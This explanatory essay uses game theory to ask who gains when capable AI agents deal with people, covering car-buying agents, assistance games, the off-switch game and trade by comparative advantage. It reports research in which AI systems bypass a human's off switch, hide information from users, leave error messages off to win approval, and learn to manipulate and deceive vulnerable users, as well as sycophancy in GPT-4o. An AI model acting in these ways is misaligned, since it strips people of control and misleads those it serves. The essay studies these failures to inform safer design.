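# Which games advanced AI agents and weaker humans play, and who gets the surplus

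## How the structure of a game decides who gains

Game theory studies situations in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists and political scientists use it to study firms, states and voters. It applies equally to dealings between people and AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Such an agent may know more than the person it deals with, plan further ahead, or talk to thousands of people at once and learn from all of them. Whether people gain or lose from dealing with it depends partly on how capable it is and partly on the structure of the game, which consists of the choices open to each party and what each party gets from every combination of those choices.

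Car buying is a small example. CarEdge, an American company, rents buyers an AI agent that haggles with dealers by email and text. *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (Smith, 2025) reports one sale in which the agent lowered the price of a Toyota RAV4 from a quoted $37,356 to $35,600. The company says the average customer saves over $1,000 and about five hours of back and forth. These are CarEdge's own figures, and they are slightly inconsistent. 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money* gives a final price of $35,800 for what looks like the same sale.

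The agent mostly reduced the dealer's share rather than making the deal larger, since the $1,756 the buyer saved is money the dealer did not get. The five hours saved are a real gain because nobody else lost them, but if the buyer values an hour at $30, they are worth $150, less than a tenth of the money that changed sides. Here the agent worked for the buyer, and the people at the dealership ended up with less. A dealer could use the same sort of agent against buyers, and the same skill would then push prices up.

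### Surplus, baseline and extraction

Suppose the buyer's next best choice is an equivalent car elsewhere for $38,000, and the dealer expects the next customer to pay $34,500. (Both numbers are invented.) These are their outside options, meaning what each party gets if they don't make a deal. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. The $3,500 gap is the surplus, which is the total the two parties gain by dealing with each other instead of taking their outside options. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. If we count payoffs in dollars above the outside option, the first quote gives the buyer $644 and the dealer $2,856, and the final price gives them $2,400 and $1,100. Both pairs add up to the $3,500 surplus.

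Haggling can also change that total. If the buyer would have given up after the first quote, an agent that keeps the talks going creates the whole $3,500. That surplus is lost if the agent refuses to take less than $34,000.

A single sale leaves little time for either side to teach the other anything. But CarEdge says customers used its agent more than 10,000 times within two months of its launch, and a dealer who meets it every week will start to adjust. A learner adjusts its behaviour to past results without modelling how the other side is steering it. A sales manager who lowers opening quotes after a month of lost sales is a learner. A shaper chooses its actions for their effect on what the learner will do later. An agent would be a shaper if it turned down acceptable offers this month so that dealers would open lower next month. Smith doesn't report CarEdge's agent doing anything like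 this.

Whether such dealers have lost anything is measured against a baseline, which is the outcome without shaping. Suppose dealers used to earn $2,000 a car. If the agent trains them into a quicker routine that cuts the cost of each sale by $1,000, and buyers keep $900 of the saving, dealers now earn $2,100. This is capture, in which the shaper takes most of a newly created surplus and the other side is no worse off than at the baseline. If dealers have instead got used to accepting $1,200, buyers gain $800 a car and dealers lose $800. This is a transfer, in which the other side's loss from the baseline accounts for all or part of the shaper's gain. Extraction means either capture or transfer.

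Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict. Compared with making no sale, the dealer who gets $1,200 is still $1,200 ahead, so the transfer looks like a favour. It therefore matters to state which baseline one is using and to keep it separate from the outside option.

### From common interest to conflict

How much one player can extract from another depends on how closely their interests align. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place games on a spectrum. At one end are common-interest games, in which whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. At the other end are games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain always comes with a loss for the other. The simplest example is a distributive game, in which players divide something and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Between these ends is a wide range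 of mixed-motive games, in which players can gain jointly but have conflicting interests over those gains.

Dafoe and colleagues think that pure conflict is rare. If games with two players and two actions each are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest, meaning that the players' rankings are not exact opposites. Adding a third player usually makes conflict less pure, because two of the three can gain by joining forces, if only against the other one. Even two opponents may find some common interest when one can help the other by giving up some of its own payoff, provided that their payoffs are not perfectly opposed. Machine-learning researchers have nonetheless given a lot of attention to games of pure conflict, and chess, go and two-player poker are among their best-known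 successes. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers make to multi-agent work go to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2% of those that economics papers make.

Two players can have some common interest, such as an outcome both want to avoid, and still disagree about which outcome is best. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses an older catalogue of the same two-by-two games, which has 78 entries instead of 144 because it ignores which player is which. Both players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the 78 games, while in the other 57, or 73%, they disagree about what is best and need some compromise. Both this count and the earlier one are correct, but neither shows how often people and AI agents will find themselves in each kind of game. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is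 also uncommon in the real world, but that is a judgement they make without counting real cases.

### Four small games

Four games cover most of the range. In the first three tables, each cell shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
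| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In chicken, each player wants the other to yield, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome. Two drivers heading toward each other on a single-lane road face this situation.

| Chicken | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Stand firm | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking or defecting is best whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

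| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The fourth is a fixed sum of 10 to divide.

| Fixed sum | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's share | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| The other's share | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Here the players always receive 10 in total, and only the split is undecided. If they could lose all of it by failing to agree, they would share an interest in agreeing, and the game would have mixed motives.

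A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing its own action alone. The stag hunt has two, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Everyone prefers the first, but a hunter does better with stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one player stands firm while the other yields. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. (Players can also randomise between their actions, which adds one more equilibrium to the stag hunt and one to chicken.)

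Treating a game as pure conflict often does a wary player little harm, at least across the space of possible games. The cautious way to play a conflict game is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst result is the least bad. This does hurt players in the stag hunt, where two maximin players both go for hare and get 3 each when they could have got 4. In chicken they both yield and get 3 each, and in the prisoner's dilemma they defect, as they would have done anyway. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) covers symmetric games with three actions per player and strict rankings of the outcomes. In 38.58% of the 56,000 such games that have an equilibrium without randomising, two maximin players both do at least as well as in every equilibrium of that kind. Where there is only one such equilibrium, maximin play coincides with it in 72.72% of games.

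### The shared part and the conflict part

There is an exact way to separate what the players have in common from what they are fighting over. Write A for the table of one player's payoffs and B for the table of the other's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game as follows:

(A, B) = ((A+B)/2, (A+B)/2) + ((A−B)/2, (B−A)/2)

The shared part is the average of the two payoffs in each cell, and both players get it. The conflict part is half the difference, which one player gains and the other loses. Applied to chicken and the stag hunt, the split gives:

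| Game and outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken: one firm, the other yields | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | +1, −1 |
| Chicken: both firm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt: both stag | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt: one hare, the other stag | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| Stag hunt: both hare | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the total is 6 whenever at least one player yields, and only the shares vary. If neither yields, the total is 0. The prisoner's dilemma has a larger conflict part, 2, in the cells where one player defects alone. In the fixed-sum game, the shared part is 5 in every cell, so it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

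The stag hunt has a larger conflict part than chicken, 1.5 against 1, although the hunters want the same thing and the drivers do not. The size of the conflict part is evidently a poor guide to who can extract surplus. Where it lies in relation to the equilibria also matters, and *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) works this out for all symmetric two-by-two games. The paper divides what a player gains by switching from one action to the other into a conflict part and a shared part. In a symmetric game, the conflict part of this gain is the same whatever the other player does, while the shared part depends on whether the other player has already switched. A player gains by switching when the two parts add up to more than zero, and the equilibria follow from that.

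| Game and switch | Conflict pull | Shared pull if the other has not switched | Shared pull if the other has switched | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, stag to hare | +1.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 | both stag; both hare |
| Chicken, yield to firm | +1 | 0 | −3 | one firm, one yielding |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperate to defect | +2 | −1 | −1 | both defect |

In the stag hunt, a player who abandons stag while the partner sticks to it gains 1.5 in the conflict part but loses 2.5 in the shared part, for a net loss of 1. In chicken, the first player to stand firm loses nothing in the shared part, and a heavy loss deters the second from doing the same. The two equilibria of chicken are therefore the cells with unequal payoffs, while those of the stag hunt are the cells with equal payoffs.

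For the player who comes off worse, the practical question is whether there is a way out. A hunter left alone with the stag gets 0 and can have 3 by switching to hare. A lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 and can have 1 by defecting. The driver who yields gets 2 and can only make it 0. An opponent who wants to keep the unequal outcome in the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma has to hold the other player in a place that the other has every reason to leave, whereas in chicken the victim's own interest does the holding. (A shaper who can influence what the other learns may find ways round this, in the prisoner's dilemma above all.)

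In chicken too, whether the 4, 2 outcome counts as a transfer depends on the baseline. Compared with mutual yielding at 3, 3, it is a transfer of 1. If the two players would otherwise have crashed at 0, 0, it is capture, because the firm player takes 4 of a new surplus of 6 and the yielding player gets the other 2. The baseline could also be the equilibrium in which both players randomise, yielding two times in three and averaging about 2.67 each. Compared with that, the firm player gains 1.33 and the yielding player loses 0.67, so the outcome is a transfer, but the loss covers only half of the gain.

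Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, turn the same split into a number between 0 for pure common interest and 1 for pure conflict. After subtracting each player's average payoff, they divide the squared size of the conflict part by the squared size of the whole game. The index works well for comparing games of one family. In a contest where players divide their resources between producing and fighting, they compute 0.236 when extra fighting wins only a proportionate share of the output and 0.433 when it wins much more. Participants in the original experiment fought more and earned less in the second version. But across the four games here, the formula gives 0.23 for chicken, 0.5 for the stag hunt, 0.8 for the prisoner's dilemma and 1 for the fixed sum. Chicken scores lowest because both players so badly want to avoid the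 crash. The formula counts that shared fear as common interest, but the same fear gives a driver who cannot turn the wheel an advantage over one who can.

### What the split takes for granted

Kalai and Kalai designed the split for players who can pay each other and sign binding agreements. Their example is two hot-dog vendors, each choosing between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The stronger vendor earns $3 a customer and the weaker $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their total is highest, at $680, when the stronger vendor has the beach alone and earns $600 while the weaker earns $80 at the airport. The weaker vendor would lose $20 by moving and so will not move without payment. If the stronger vendor pays the weaker $160, they end with $440 and $240, each $140 more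 than when they shared the beach.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, interpret such figures in two steps. The players first take the best shared payoff, here $340 each. The strategically weaker player then pays the stronger one an amount, here $100, that depends on how far each could outplay the other if they cared only about coming out ahead. The stronger player therefore gets a larger share, even though the agreement leaves both better off. Without the binding agreement and the payment, the players don't earn the $280 surplus.

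The split also assumes that the two players' payoffs can be added, which is easy when both are in dollars. Doubling only one driver's payoffs in chicken gives neither driver a reason to act differently, but it changes the payoffs from mutual yielding from 3, 3 to 3, 6 and raises the conflict part from 0 to 1.5. There is no obvious exchange rate between a person's welfare and whatever quantity an AI system pursues, so any measure of how much they conflict depends on a choice of scale. The equilibria don't depend on that choice, which is another reason to look at them first.

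*Decomposition of games* (2019) reviews several other ways to break a game into parts, including a division into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic components. Roughly, the potential component holds incentives that all players could follow by raising one shared quantity, the harmonic component holds incentives that run in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the nonstrategic component holds whatever a player receives regardless of its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other's cooperation always adds 3. That 3 is nonstrategic, so it has no influence on what its recipient should do, yet it is most of what each player can win or lose. A shaper would aim for this part, because a player gets it by changing the other player's behaviour.

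### Which game people and AI agents play

Dafoe and colleagues place a person and a successfully aligned AI, one whose preferences are as the person intends, at the common-interest edge of the range, and call this an edge case among problems of cooperation. Researchers disagree about how typical it will be. Some model the relationship as an assistance game, where human and AI share one reward that only the human knows at the start, so the AI does best by helping the person. Others argue that even very unequal parties gain by trading according to comparative advantage. Others expect the two sides mainly to divide scarce resources, with outside options and the power to commit first determining who gets what. Still others see a contest over who can switch off, retrain or disempower whom, with the payoffs of chicken or the prisoner's dilemma.

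## The case for common interest: AI as an assistant

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that a person and an AI need not have a conflict of interest. An employee wants more pay and shorter hours whatever the employer wants, but a machine could have the single aim of satisfying one person's preferences, without knowing at the start what they are. It would then have no separate payoff to pursue at her expense. It would influence her only to learn what she wants or to help her get it, and she would influence it by teaching it her preferences.

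### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this view into a game between a human and a robot, which can be any AI assistant. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what people want by watching what they do. In the cooperative version, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, the person can help. The game has seven parts, which the paper illustrates with two players who make office supplies.

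| Part | Meaning | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | paperclips and staples in stock, and the round |
| A_H, A_R | actions open to the human and to the robot | human: two items in any mix; robot: 90 of one item or 50 of each |
| T | probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | new items join the stock |
| Θ | possible values of θ, which only the human sees | a paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple 1 − θ |
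| R | one reward for both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| P₀ | probability of each starting state and each θ | for instance, an empty stock and every θ equally likely |
| γ | how much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | for instance, 1 |

The human makes her two items first, and then the robot works alone. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 in the first round. The robot now infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51.

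In this game the human does the shaping, and the robot gains exactly as much as she does. The conflict part of the game is zero everywhere, so neither capture nor transfer can happen. The players can still misunderstand each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot can learn from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting. If she always makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot learns nothing about her preferences by watching her.

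In common-interest games, unlike in chicken, moving first doesn't threaten the other player. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best equilibrium in these games is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome a player gets by committing first to a strategy to which the other responds optimally. Coordination and computation remain difficult. The paper studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees the human's actions and the resulting rewards but never her preferences. The assistant can use any no-regret learner, which over time does about as well on average as the best single fixed action would have. If the human also uses a suitable method, the two players' average reward reaches at least about 63% of what the best joint plan would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory,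 no efficient method can guarantee more.

That guarantee covers people whose preferences change, but only if the changes don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when the changes do depend on earlier rounds, learning to assist well faces fundamental limits. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that can change what a person wants, which is the obvious worry when one side is much better at influencing the other.

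### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an AI that serves a person's preferences will let her turn it off. The AI is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her allow it or press the switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI believes the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If she makes no errors, she allows the action only when it is good for her, so deferring yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

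In general, the AI never loses by deferring to a rational human, and it strictly gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her. It gains because her decision carries information. If she presses the switch, the action must have been bad, so an AI that shares her goals has no reason to resist. If the switch went off at random, the AI would learn nothing by waiting.

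Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e. She then allows the good action only with probability 1 − e and lets the bad one through with probability e, so deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. Beyond that point, an AI that cares only about her payoff will bypass her. The threshold also depends on how sure the AI is that the action is good:

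| AI's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to an error-free human | Error rate at which bypassing starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An AI has less reason to defer to humans who are much weaker than it is. A better-informed AI is more certain, so it tolerates fewer human errors, and people make more errors when they judge plans they only partly understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

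A single error rate is a simplification, because the imperfect human in the paper's model makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If she wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time, deferring still yields about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any AI belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also model a human of limited rationality and find that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

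In the model, the AI bypasses the person only when that is better for her on average, so she loses control but no expected payoff. This depends on the AI's estimates being right. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.8, the AI believes it is 0.99, and she errs 10% of the time. The AI acts at once and she gets 4 on average, when deferring would have given her 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an AI more uncertain than the evidence supports makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and that the loss of value is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

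### Whether such assistants can be built

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method and used it to solve somewhat larger games, in which the simulated human taught and the robot treated her actions as teaching. But the games in this early work still had only around ten possible goals or fewer. Whether assistance games work at a realistic size matters because Russell argued in 2019 that they could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

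In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game in an environment based on Minecraft. A human player and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space with ten block types, including air, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players receive +1 for each correct action and −1 for each incorrect one.

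PPO, a standard trial-and-error training method, produced assistants that built between 0% and 7% of the house. Early in training most of their blocks were wrong, so they learned to do almost nothing. The AssistanceZero method separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search procedure adapted from a chess and Go program uses those predictions to compare possible moves. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's block actions from 200 to 158.

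Real players then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked that when a player corrected a mistake by breaking one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke others like them.

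The study is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at this scale, but weaker evidence that they work better than the training behind today's chatbots. That training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with models trained through the earlier stages of that training, because RLHF is hard to apply in their environment. Their reward also counts only blocks, which is reasonable for a Minecraft house but leaves out a person's wish to become a better builder. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites studies in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed engagement, motivation and learning.

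Language is harder, because nobody can list everything a user might want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language models without retraining them. Its assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent. Before asking a question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much better it would do with them than by acting now. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying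 questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning didn't by itself make them more attentive to what the user meant. Language models played the users in all of these tests, and real people may answer less clearly.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) offers an alternative that doesn't require guessing a person's goals. It trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important decisions to the person, on the theory that this keeps many choices open to her whatever she wants.

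### When the two sides see different things

In the original games, the only private information is the person's preferences. A capable AI would usually also know many things that she does not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case, even an assistant that perfectly shares her reward may hide information from her.

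An assistant may hide information from a user to pass on something it can't say directly. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only help by removing the rest from the list. It may also hide information to find out what she wants. In another example, a user must choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her, so it makes one of them look like a graphics machine to learn which kind she prefers.

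Human error gives the assistant a further reason to withhold information. A user has to choose between two settings. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a user who reads the summary values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7. If she errs more often when the options seem closer in value, as in a standard model of noisy choice, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

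The problem with the CUDA list disappears if the assistant can tell her everything without any time or effort. The trick with the two computers disappears too if she can tell it everything just as easily. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problems in practice, since explanations take time and people may not understand them. They also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When her choices were close to random, the best assistant hid as many as it could and effectively chose for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. As she became more rational, hiding too many made the outcome worse.

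Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find something similar for shutdown. A person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both players these payoffs:

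| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the pair averages 7/4, more than under any other plan. So even when the human is perfectly rational, the best assistant sometimes makes it impossible for her to stop it.

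Giving the human more information can leave her with less control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then defers to her less often. The assistant can always defer without lowering the payoff if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. A much more capable AI would be closer to the second case, and would fall short of it mainly because she would know her own preferences better than it could predict them.

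Designers could insist on deference anyway. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate utilities that, in an adapted version of this game, guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the assistant accepts correction and shutdown. In the file-deletion example, always waiting would lower the pair's reward by 0.75 on average. That loss may be acceptable if the designers aren't sure that the assistant has the shared reward.

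### Training on approval changes the game

The main objection to this view is that the AI systems people use don't share a reward with them. Developers train these systems on what raters or users approve of, and may also care about how long people stay and how much they pay. Approval is a good training signal as long as people can see and judge everything the assistant has done. When they can't, the assistant can get a better rating without producing a better result.

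An example from Emmons and colleagues shows the difference. An assistant installs software on a machine with error messages turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant turns the messages on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. If it leaves them off, her best choice is to skip the experiment and get 0. An assistant that shares her reward turns them on. Now suppose the assistant instead gets one point whenever she sees no error. (The points are invented.) It averages 0.5 with the messages on and 1 with them off, so it leaves them off. Compared with honest reporting, her payoff falls by 0.5 and the assistant's score rises by 0.5, which is a transfer. If she assumes that no error message means success and runs the experiment,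 her average drops to −0.5.

Even a small change to the reward can give an assistant a reason to work against the human. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to help their PPO assistants by rewarding them only for blocks they placed themselves. They warned that this was no longer an assistance game, because an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

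Language models can learn to exploit approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which makes the problem harder to detect. The settings were deliberately exploitable, so the results show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

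A related problem has since appeared in a widely used product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites two 2025 posts in which OpenAI addressed sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in its model GPT-4o. There is less evidence about engagement and revenue. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users thought sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep them using the product. This shows what users suspect, but it is little evidence of how any company trains its models.

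Defenders of the assistance view can reply that all this is a design fault, not a necessary part of the relation between people and AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that employees have desires of their own, whereas an AI is misaligned only because its designers can't fully state what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest a fix for chatbots. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant doesn't know at first, and a second language model would judge at the end of the conversation whether the task was done, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, and the assistant would gain by finding bugs that the user had missed.

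The reply refutes the claim that an AI must have interests opposed to its user's, but it is less convincing about the AI systems that companies will sell. If a provider earns more when people stay longer, an assistant trained to increase those earnings acts for the provider, much as CarEdge's agent acts for the buyer against the dealer. Better training methods don't remove the provider's incentive to reward something other than the user's interests.

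The off-switch result applies to an AI that is already trying to optimise the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting an AI to do that "a difficult open problem". If training leaves the AI with other goals, it has no built-in reason to defer, and any common interest would have to come from another source, such as gains from trade.

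## The case for common interest: trade between unequal parties

An AI could have goals unrelated to anything people want and still gain from trading with them. Suppose an AI cares only about how many paperclips exist. A company could hire it to do the accounts, and it could spend its pay on paperclips. Neither side would need to care about the other's goals, provided each had something the other wanted. On this view, people and advanced AI are in a mixed-motive game and disagree only about the terms of the deal.

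Economists usually use comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo set out in 1817, to argue that a person could still offer something to an AI that does everything better.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI and a human both make computer chips and poems, and both want some of each. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Chips per hour | Poems per hour | Cost of one poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 chip |
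| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 chip |

The AI is 100 times better than the human at making chips and 50 times better at writing poems. But it can't spend the same minute on both, so it gives up one chip for each poem it writes. The human gives up only half a chip, so she has a comparative advantage in poems. If she sells poems to the AI at any price between half a chip and one chip, both gain. Below that range she would do better making chips herself, and above it the AI would do better writing its own poems.

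In an hour, the human writes two poems. This saves the AI the 72 seconds it would have spent writing them, which is enough time to make two chips. She could have used her hour to make one chip instead. Trade therefore produces a surplus of one chip per hour of her work, compared with each working alone, and the exchange rate between poems and chips determines who gets it.

| Price of a poem, in chips | Human's gain per hour | AI's gain per hour |
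|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Comparative advantage implies that a poem will sell for between half a chip and one chip, but it doesn't determine the exact price. At 0.55 chips, the AI takes 90% of the surplus and the human is only slightly better off than she was alone, which is capture. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is mostly optimistic about human work, but it acknowledges that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the benefits. Competition usually determines the price. If many people offer poems to a single AI, the price falls toward half a chip, and if many AIs compete for the time of a few people, it rises toward one.

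The surplus doesn't grow as the AI improves. If the AI becomes 100 times faster at both tasks, it still gives up one chip to write a poem, so an hour of her work still creates a surplus of one chip, but the AI can now make that chip in 0.36 seconds instead of 36. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. In the example, trade stops once explaining, checking and paying take more than 36 seconds of the AI's time per hour of her work, or 0.36 seconds for the faster AI. Trade also stops if her poems are so much worse that the AI values each at less than half a chip. The same essay predicts that quality will matter a great deal, since few patients would choose a human surgeon over an AI surgeon with a higher success rate.

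An AI that writes a poem gives up making a chip only because its time is limited. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith relies on this limit to answer the fear that people will become obsolete like horses. He argues that if there are only so many AIs, they will all be busy with their most valuable work, which leaves other work for people. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* compares AIs to highly skilled workers, who can't teach at a university while they are working on an assembly line. If AI time were unlimited, an AI could write an extra poem without giving up anything else, so it would have no reason to pay a person for one.

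Econlib argues that computing power will stay scarce, partly because transistors can shrink only about 140-fold before they reach the width of an atom. But that figure measures width, and transistors lie on a flat surface, so the number that fit on it could grow by the square of 140, or nearly 20,000-fold. Land and electricity, which Econlib also mentions, are more convincing limits, but they are less comforting because people need land and energy to stay alive.

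### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this comparison is wrong about ants, because they could do useful work that people couldn't get by force. They could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks and check inside walls for smoke.

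Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean up crumbs. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 of sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5 kg animal in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she expects on a small cafeteria's floor. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Her figures are rough, but they would have to be far off for hiring ants not to be worthwhile.

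According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or offer to pay them for it. Ants may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. People and AI can talk to each other and remember what they promised. They wouldn't need to share many concepts to trade. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

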